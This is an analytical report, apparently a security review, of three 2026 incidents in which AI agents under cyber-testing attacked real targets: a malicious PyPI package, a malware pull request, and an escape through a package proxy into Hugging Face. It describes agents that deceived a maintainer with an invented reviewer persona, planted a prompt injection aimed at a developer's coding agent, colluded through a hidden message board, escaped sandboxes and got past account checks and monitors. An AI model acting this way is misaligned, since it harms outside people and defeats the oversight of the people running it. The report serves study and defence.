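A more telling experiment measured what the model did. Anthropic restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of attempts, the model then said that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of attempts. Telling it bluntly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of attempts it still looked for a simulated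 way to upload it.

The results fit a model that keeps going unless it is sure it will hurt someone, which is a dangerous rule for an agent that can publish software. If it had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, doubt should have stopped it more often. Certainty that the harm was real did stop it, so it wasn't indifferent to real harm. Reminders of the exercise's limits also lost their effect quickly. A reminder just before the next action stopped the model 90% of the time, but one given three steps earlier stopped it only 40% of the time.

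These figures have limits because AI graders classified most of the responses, and the replays started partway through a run in which the model was already misbehaving. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that the model doubted its own statements, and found weak hints, which Anthropic calls inconclusive.

An outside opinion would be valuable because Anthropic is judging its own product and has already changed its mind once. It has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents. METR initially has eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission to question employees, who may share confidential information.

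### Names that nobody has registered

The attack depended on a package name that appeared in a document but that nobody had registered. Suppose the web shop's setup guide for new developers includes a command to install "shop-dates", a package that a former colleague planned but never published. The command fails harmlessly until a stranger registers the name. After that, anyone who follows the guide runs the stranger's code. The labels given to mlflow-ui, dependency confusion (in OSV's record) and typosquatting (by Hakan), don't quite fit. The name didn't belong to an existing internal package, and a developer would have reached the malicious one by typing exactly what was in the instructions.

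Coding models create more of these names when they recommend packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages the models named were real. Of about 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

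An attacker has to predict an invented name to exploit it, so the researchers also tested whether the models repeated the names. They reran prompts that had produced invented names ten more times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. The repeated names are dangerous because anyone can find them by asking the same model ordinary questions.

Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates don't apply to current ones. A much lower rate could still matter because agents install so many packages. Bloom estimates that a developer's machine installs 350 packages a month. If a model invented one name in a thousand, that machine would request a nonexistent package about once every three months. An agent could look up each name before installing it, but this wouldn't help once an attacker had registered the name.

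### Account checks, reserved names and private indexes

PyPI's account checks delayed the attack for more than a thousand actions before the model got past them. By contrast, hackerbot-claw's campaign included no clear case of an agent defeating a working control. Checks like these deter people partly by wasting their time, and an agent with hours to spend is harder to deter. PyPI's mandatory two-factor authentication protects an account from thieves, but it isn't meant to stop the person or program that opened the account.

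The web shop could register "shop-dates" itself and publish an empty package under that name. This is easy and reliable for a name the company knows about. It doesn't work well for names that models invent, because there are so many. Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 different ones, and newer models may invent others.

Ten days before the attack, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that this stops an attacker from adding malicious files to a release that people already trust. The rule has no effect on a new project, whose releases are all new.

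A private index, an internal server that offers only packages the organization has approved, gives stronger protection when developers' machines install from nowhere else. A request for an unapproved name then fails, whether the name came from an old guide or a coding model. The protection disappears if the server automatically fetches missing packages from PyPI, as an ordinary package proxy does. Before approving each new package, somebody also has to check what it is, not just that it exists.

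Pinning helps later installations more than the first one. pip's strict mode would have refused to install mlflow-ui if the setup instructions gave no digest for it, but a developer might then have recorded the malicious file's digest to get past the error.

None of these consumer-side controls was really tested in July, because the instructions belonged to an imaginary company. The package reached real machines only because security vendors install new packages on purpose.

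### A scanner that kept its credentials within reach

A waiting period before installing new packages would protect an ordinary developer from one that was public for less than an hour. A malware scanner has to check new packages without that delay, so it needs a safe way to run dangerous code.

Sharma, whose company StepSecurity also scans packages, says Anthropic confirmed in writing that it was not the affected vendor. He gives three rules for this work:

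- Each package runs in a new, isolated environment that the scanner destroys afterwards.
- The environment contains no credentials that give access to anything valuable.
- A monitor records every program the package starts and every outside address it contacts.

The second rule alone would have prevented this break-in, because there would have been nothing useful for the package to steal. Anthropic believes the affected vendor's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Anthropic reports stolen credentials from only one of the 15 systems, which suggests that most vendors already isolate their scanners well enough, but that one system gave the model a way into a real company.

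Sharma also argues that registries will keep accepting packages from anyone, so users have to defend themselves. He sells products for that purpose, and he undervalues PyPI's response in July, when it quarantined the package before any ordinary users were known to have installed it.

### How much fast removal helps

PyPI has removed other malicious releases quickly in 2026, though the times vary a good deal:

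| Release | Reported or published | Time available on PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| telnyx | Reported 2 April | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| mlflow-ui | 18 July | Under 18 minutes, by the registry's log |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 17 November | 31 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 17 November | 8 minutes |

A one-day waiting period would have kept out all five. Without one, a malicious release of a popular package can do harm within half an hour. In the telnyx case, the first report took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive and PyPI took another 1 hour 57 minutes to act on it, so faster detection alone would have shortened only the first of those delays.

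Removing one file also doesn't necessarily end an attack. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* that the attacker uploaded a second malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework about two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first. Mythos 5 likewise started on another package.

A package proxy may also have saved a copy. PyPI now publishes each project's status, including whether it is quarantined, in a form that installers and mirrors can read. A proxy can check this status and stop supplying its copy, but if it doesn't, it may keep giving developers the malicious file.

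### What a signature would have shown

If Mythos 5 had signed mlflow-ui through Sigstore with its new email account, the signature would have been valid. It would have identified the account but not shown that an AI model was using it.

A developer could have caught the deception by requiring a signature from the genuine MLflow project. But the setup instructions named a package that had never had a publisher, so the developer had no established identity to compare with.

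According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the project's October release, which stole credentials. As with TanStack, checking the signer's identity would not have exposed the malicious code.

### Stopping the agent before it publishes

Cutting the test environment off from the internet was the simplest control and the first to fail. Anthropic says the incidents would not have happened if this had been done as planned. A prompt that said which systems were out of bounds might also have helped, though the experiment with reminders suggests that a model can gradually stop following such a rule. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes the security executive Kok Tin Gan, who argues for controlling what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval.

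Anthropic ran the test without the filters it puts on its released models, to measure what the model could do. It later checked whether its monitors would have caught the attack. The filters for cyberattacks would have blocked it almost immediately, because the prompt openly asked for an attack. A monitor that Anthropic uses for its coding agent would have denied 66% of the model's actions. In replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around these denials with similar actions, but only in fairly simple ways.

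Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions. It could read the model's reasoning, including the repeated statements that nothing was real, and treated them as true. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads an agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake, so it is safer to have at least one that sees only what the agent does.

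### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built simulations of the exercise, again with no permitted way to succeed, and tested several models in them. It counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Anthropic separately measured how often models tried to escape a sandbox (an isolated environment) during ordinary programming work.

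| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models in this comparison, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but in the exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier rather than part of a steady trend.

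A training decision may partly explain the model's behavior. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the behavior, but that it has not found a single root cause.

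The percentages probably overstate how often a model would do this in normal use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models also took harmful actions only after writing that at least part of the situation was fake. They were right in these tests, so it is hard to tell bad judgment from a correct guess.

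## The UK AI Security Institute's test, July 2026: an agent pressed a maintainer to accept malware

A week after Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, agents running the same model began to target real people during another security test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization within the British government, was running the test. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a pull request containing malware to an open-source project, then invented a second person to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the change.

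### The test and its numbers

UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. In each run, an agent worked alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. The institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It chose this setup to measure what the models could do with a human attacker's resources, whereas Anthropic's test had been online by mistake.

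In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These shares are only a rough guide. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that did this in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of not doing it in nine runs. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. A single Mythos 5 agent also took most of the 19 actions, as part of one long effort.

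### How the attack unfolded

The agent mistakenly targeted two projects, myNetwork and myPhotos, that had nothing to do with the test. It had searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found their developer, whose email address used a domain that also appeared in the test network's record of recent internet lookups. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent concluded that infecting the projects would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

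Under the name miraholt31, the agent sent myNetwork a pull request that was supposed to fix a crash. The change contained hidden code for installing malware. The agent also tried other ways to get it accepted:

- It filed a bug report on myPhotos containing a hidden prompt injection, aimed at the developer's AI coding agent.
- It emailed two developers under invented names. Some of the emails led to malware meant to steal GitHub credentials, which would have let the agent accept its own pull request.
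- It left a false message for other AI agents to read, which said that the pull request already had approval.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request. Reuters reports that he had been turned down for more than 20 internships that summer and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio. He posted a public warning that the change contained malware, and while investigating he also found the planted bug report.

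The agent denied wrongdoing and then, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, replaced the malicious code with a new variant while publicly claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake. Using a second account, it posed as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report that includes some of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to wait a few minutes between the two accounts' comments so that the second would look like independent feedback. It then used the first account to thank the second for its help.

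The maintainer sided with Demir and closed the pull request for security reasons. The run ended on 28 July, after the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found the pull request and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm. The institute's diagram shows a 34.5-hour timeline. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

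### What stopped the pull request

Human review stopped the malware. The agent needed the approval of a maintainer, the only person who could give it, and the maintainer refused. In the pipelines that hackerbot-claw attacked in February, a stranger's code ran before anyone had looked at it.

The invented reviewer had no formal power, and its praise would not have counted as an approval under SLSA's two-person rule. The agent relied on social pressure, as the accounts around Jia Tan had done at XZ Utils, but its whole effort took place within four days and it had no record of useful work.

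The false identities had some effect on Demir. He told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone, and that he had taken the other side for a human because it was clearly lying. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Both steps gave him evidence that didn't depend on who, or how many people, seemed to be arguing with him.

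Running the code carried some risk. The institute's diagram shows that when a suspicious outsider, probably Demir, tested the code in an isolated environment, the agent briefly had access to that environment. In Anthropic's test, similar access to a security vendor's scanner had exposed working credentials. This time the environment was built to contain such code, and it seems to have done so.

### Was the margin narrow?

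UK AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow", because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. This is clearly true of Demir's part, since he had no role in the project and happened to be looking for something to do in the right week.

It is harder to say how close the maintainer came to accepting the change. The maintainer refused it after Demir's warning, and Reuters could not reach them, so we don't know whether they would have found the malware alone. A maintainer can also leave a stranger's pull request unanswered forever, which is an advantage over controls that must detect an attack in time. The margin looks narrow mainly because there was no other known safeguard if the maintainer misjudged the change.

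A barrier of this kind also becomes less effective as attempts multiply. If maintainers wrongly accepted one malicious pull request in a hundred, 100 attempts on different projects would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, told Reuters that agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attacks.

If the maintainer had accepted the change, a scan, a waiting period or a pipeline with few permissions might still have limited the damage. The test did not reach these defenses because the malware never got into the project.

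### Checking contributors

GitHub's enforcement slowed the agents but did not stop them. According to SC Media, GitHub suspended an account that had created several malicious repositories, and an agent appealed. Agents also shared accounts, so an account name did not reliably correspond to one agent, let alone one person. GitHub told Reuters that it suspended the false personas under its rules on deception and hacking.

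Unlike Jia Tan, neither identity in the argument had a real past, so checking the age and history of their accounts would probably have exposed both.

Stricter rules can shut out people who help. Demir, who found the malware, was himself a stranger to myNetwork. A rule that let only established contributors join discussions would have kept out both him and the agent's second account. It would be better to limit who can propose code, as TanStack considered doing after its own attack, and let strangers keep reporting problems. A maintainer can judge a warning by its evidence, which takes less trust than accepting a change.

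### The causes the institute names

Nobody instructed the agent to deceive people. UK AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agent pursuing its task persistently, and names several conditions that contributed.

One was a mistake in the instructions. Some agents working on the harder of the two simulated networks received the prompt for the easier one and wrongly concluded that the task had no solution within its intended limits. An apparently impossible task may well lead a model to try methods its operators didn't intend, but the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went outside those limits in some runs with the right instructions.

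The agents also had not been "explicitly told" what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to the technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute had thought such instructions unnecessary for models that developers had already trained to behave well. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and concedes that it did not revisit that decision soon enough.

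Finally, the test had no live monitoring of the agents. General security monitoring detected the incident afterward. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He considers this the common failure in several recent incidents, whether the internet connection was deliberate or accidental.

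The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) rightly argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The July setup did not meet that standard.

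### Would a clearer warning have helped?

At one point in the run, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but it still treated the developers as characters in the exercise. To find out how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the run in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and added as many as 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task in others.

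After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs, but an operator could not rely on that prohibition alone.

The model's arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that myNetwork's developer must be an AI because the developer kept a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, which fits Anthropic's explanation of the PyPI attack. They suspect that training rewarded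 models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks, but they had no access to the training process and their evidence is indirect.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, and measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it did not go through with an attack |
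|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it ran into or expected practical difficulties, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up its plan because it could not get an email address or a GitHub account. Account checks are therefore more useful against agents than they might seem from the July attacks, although they only delayed Mythos 5 at PyPI.

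The low rates for newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behavior and may have held back for that reason. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. However, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that the model often attacked after reasoning about the scope of its task, and sometimes declared that outsiders were in scope.

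The institute was investigating its own test and worked closely with Anthropic, which made the model, so an outside check is important. By October the institute was sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. That review is separate from METR's agreement with Anthropic, which concerns the incidents in Anthropic's own tests.

### New, or to be expected?

UK AISI describes the behavior as "possible, sustained, and new". It says it had not previously seen an agent show autonomy and deception this clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyberattack filters attacked real targets, but he was surprised that the institute had not restricted their network access. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it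 hacks," and added that talk of an AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind it.

Willison and Mitchell are right that an attack of some kind was foreseeable. By the time the institute's runs went wrong, Mythos 5 had already attacked real systems from Anthropic's test, though Anthropic had not yet disclosed this. But the setup explains the hacking better than it explains the agent's treatment of Demir. The agent had no target to break into when it answered him. It invented a witness to protect its earlier work from a member of the public. People had done this to maintainers before, but an agent doing it without being told to is new enough to justify the institute's description.

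Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, points out that models from several developers have behaved similarly, even though those developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. He takes this as a sign that the behavior is hard to get rid of. He also defends the experiment as good science, apart from the missing monitor.

### Agents in ordinary use

The 21% figure for Mythos 5 is very weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in normal work, because the institute had asked for hacking, removed the filters and sometimes supplied the wrong instructions. It tested configurations the public cannot buy, and it knows of no clear case of similar activity outside testing. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

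Mythos 5 justified its attack by claiming that real people were simulated, and models sometimes make that mistake outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model used internally reasoned that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of cases, or about one in 130. Most of those cases were presumably harmless, but an agent with publishing rights could do real damage if it acted on that belief.

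The case also shows what an agent could do for someone who wanted a maintainer to accept malware. Mitchell thinks people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to cause harm are a more immediate danger than agents that exceed their instructions. The two look the same to a maintainer, because Demir could not tell that he was arguing with a machine, or that it was part of a government test.

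## OpenAI's test, July 2026: agents turned a package proxy into a way out

OpenAI had cut its test off from the internet, whereas Anthropic had left its own test connected by mistake and UK AISI had done so on purpose. But between 8 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through the server that supplied them with packages and broke into the model hub Hugging Face. In the process, they swapped a container image, attacked the package server with a malicious package, and got a proposed change into Hugging Face's build pipeline.

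### A sealed test with one opening

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent ran in an isolated container without direct internet access. Agents often need to install packages, so OpenAI gave them a package proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, which could reach the internet. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated".

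Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. As in the other tests, the filters against cyberattacks were off.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. UK AISI also suspected that an apparently impossible task contributed to its own incident, and OpenAI's figures are better evidence for that explanation.

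### From a note to a break-in

Agents began misusing the proxy two months earlier, during training:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that needs files from the internet tries to make the proxy fetch them. It fails, but leaves a file on the proxy |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note on the proxy asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw to make the proxy contact outside addresses for them |
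| 26 June | Agents exploit another flaw to become administrators of the proxy |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the proxy, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy and start a new message board, writing their messages as folder names |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
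| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The board carried instructions as well as technical discoveries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization. Some other agents read the board and refused to join in.

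The agents had guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their tasks. Its servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and a dataset can make a computer run code if the software opening it allows this. The agents uploaded malicious datasets that made the servers first reveal credentials and then run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

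Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, also traces the break-in to a malicious dataset. The company detected the attack with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### A container image under a trusted name

One of the supply-chain attacks took place inside OpenAI's systems and played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Starting on 9 July, an agent tried to take control of the machine its task required it to attack. That machine would run a container image from CyberGym, a related set of security tests. If the agent could replace the image, the machine would run the agent's code at startup.

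Agents had found a leaked credential for someone's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI does not name, and used it to upload their own image. An agent then exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory to make the proxy fetch this image and store it under the trusted CyberGym image's name.

The substitution worked, so later requests for the CyberGym image could have received the agent's version. But OpenAI found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran it. For that to happen, a matching machine had to start or restart and get its image from the altered cache. OpenAI does not say that any control prevented this, so the timing may have been lucky.

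JFrog published the flaw on 12 August and rated its severity medium, perhaps because it works only under specific conditions. It could still do serious harm, since a trusted name would lead to an attacker's program. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*, reports that the US agency CISA added it to its list of flaws known to have been exploited. The listing alone doesn't show that anyone besides OpenAI's agents has used the flaw.

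### Would a digest or signature have caught it?

A container image's manifest lists the digests of the image's files, so the manifest's own digest covers the whole image. A machine that requested the CyberGym image only by name would have accepted the agent's version. Pinning the genuine image's digest would have made the machine reject that version. This works even if an attacker controls the proxy, as long as the expected digest comes from somewhere else, such as a protected configuration file for the test.

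Checking the publisher's signature would also have caught the substitution, because the agents could upload an image but could not sign it as CyberGym's publisher. The machine about to run the image should do this check, because an attacker who controls the proxy can replace an image after the proxy has checked it. The agents had full control of this proxy by 13 July.

The two checks differ when the attacker has more than access to the cache:

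| Attack | Digest pinned before the attack | Signature check on the machine that runs the image |
|---|---|---|
| Put a false image in the proxy's cache | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Replace the image with an older, genuine one that has a known flaw | Rejects it | Accepts it, unless the machine also checks that the image is current |
| Steal the publisher's signing key and sign a false image | Rejects it | Accepts it |
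| Take over the machine that does the check | The attacker can turn the check off | The attacker can turn the check off |

The agents stole a signing key on 13 July, but it signed administrator logins for the proxy, not images. It would have let them replace files in the cache, but not forge a publisher's signature. If an attacker has the publisher's key, pinning a digest helps only until somebody updates the pin. If a developer pins the digest of a new release that the attacker signed, neither the signature check nor the digest check will give a warning.

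When a set of tests rarely changes, pinning is probably the better first step, because it requires nothing from the publisher. A signature check is more convenient when images change often, since nobody has to record a new digest each time. OpenAI has not said whether its test machines used either method, but it says a machine could have run the false image automatically, which suggests that at least some used neither.

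### A Ruby package aimed at the proxy

On 13 July the agents attacked the proxy itself with a malicious package. They uploaded a Ruby package to the same outside account and got Artifactory to fetch and store it. Artifactory also reads information inside Ruby packages, including their dependencies, and a flaw in how it did this let the package run code on the proxy.

This attack fully succeeded. The agents stole the key for administrator logins and used it to make themselves administrators. The attack did not require any other machine to install the package, and OpenAI does not report that any did.

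Many defenses against malicious packages would therefore not have helped. Blocking installation scripts on a developer's machine, or making that machine wait a week before installing, does not protect a server that opens the package on its way there. In Anthropic's test, a security vendor similarly lost credentials because its scanner ran an untrusted package where it could access working credentials. A proxy could read packages in a separate, isolated process that has no access to the proxy's signing keys.

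The theft also made a later break-in possible. Agents left the stolen key and the code for forging logins in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found them and became administrators again. That day agents also read 956 stored secrets and took control of the cluster of machines that the proxy ran on. Trivy's attackers had returned because its maintainers had not fully replaced the exposed credentials, whereas OpenAI had not yet discovered that a key had been stolen.

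### A draft pull request at Hugging Face

Also on 13 July, agents used a stolen Hugging Face key to change one of the company's private code repositories and open a draft pull request. This started the build pipeline, which ran the agents' code and contacted an outside address. The agents had already run code on the production servers.

The pull request was then closed and its branch deleted. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach a release or a production system. OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request or whether the agents ever tried to merge it, so the attack does not show whether Hugging Face's controls on merging were strong.

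hackerbot-claw had likewise got pipelines to run code before a maintainer accepted it. That attacker was a stranger to the projects, whereas these agents held a valid key and could write to the repository. Extra caution with strangers would not necessarily have applied to them. Keeping valuable credentials out of jobs that run unreviewed code would still limit the damage, whoever proposes the change.

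Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean, and it found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It published these findings three days after the pull request, while still investigating, but OpenAI's much longer report of 26 August doesn't describe any malicious package or image reaching Hugging Face's users either. A thief could have reached those users more directly with the 14 leaked user credentials. These had write access, so the thief could probably have changed the models or datasets in those accounts without touching the company's own code.

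### One credential and one proxy for everyone

OpenAI had given many workloads the same proxy credential, which let them upload files, so the agents didn't need to hack anything to create their first message board. An agent left a file, and agents in unrelated runs could read it. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) points out that even a leftover upload credential can become a shared memory for agents.

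Taking that credential away did not stop the agents from communicating. After the rebuild, they created folders without logging in and put their messages in the folders' names. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to give each run its own proxy or make the shared one read-only. Either change would also have made it harder for a stolen key or a working attack to pass from one run to the next.

The proxy's internet connection created the other problem. Agents could not contact Hugging Face directly, but any flaw that let them choose where the proxy sent its requests gave them a way to reach it through the proxy. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, warns that blocking outbound internet access may not close every way out. It cites an earlier weakness in ChatGPT's code environment, which blocked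 web traffic but still allowed the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Researchers showed that these lookups could carry data out and commands in.

A safer arrangement is to fill a server with approved packages and then disconnect it from the internet. An agent might still break into that server and swap its contents, so the machines would still need to check digests. But the agent could not use it to reach Hugging Face. Agents also could not install a package nobody thought to include, but that limitation seems acceptable in a test that asks models to attack things.

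### Proxies as targets

A package proxy is also a good target outside AI testing because many machines trust it, it often holds credentials, and it usually has an internet connection. JFrog published 43 flaws in Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with eight in all of 2024. OpenAI's models had reported some of the new ones, so the increase probably reflects a much more thorough search rather than a sudden decline in the product.

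Two other flaws in the same batch as the image flaw, both rated high, could let an attacker put untrusted content or false package information into the cache. In August 2024, JFrog had fixed a critical flaw that could also lead to cache poisoning. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting another Artifactory flaw that could give an outsider administrative access.

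JFrog argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs protect JFrog's other customers, but OpenAI's experience shows the risk of relying on them, since a patch can't cover a flaw that only the agent has found. OpenAI had rebuilt the proxy and blocked the known route to administrator access by 6 July. Its tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet again.

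### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the proxy as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
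- On 5 July, after the proxy crashed, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs of a full takeover. They repaired the proxy, and the tests resumed two days later.

The leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other employees had seen it in May and June. This looks more like a failure to pass on information than a failure to detect the agents. Each team dealt with the part of the problem it saw, and the repair on 5 and 6 July addressed only the proxy, leaving the agents free to look for another flaw.

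OpenAI then missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led it to investigate its agents, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and linked the agents to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter summary, OpenAI wrote that they should have triggered one, which is the fairer description.

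The outside check on this account is limited. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The May and June warnings and the 19 July takeover fall outside those dates, so what the public knows about them comes mostly from OpenAI.

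### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and shut down the model that had driven the attack. It is planning future tests on the assumption that an agent will break into some machine or service. Riskier workloads must now run in virtual machines, which isolate an agent from the underlying computer more strongly than containers do. They also sit behind two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent escape.

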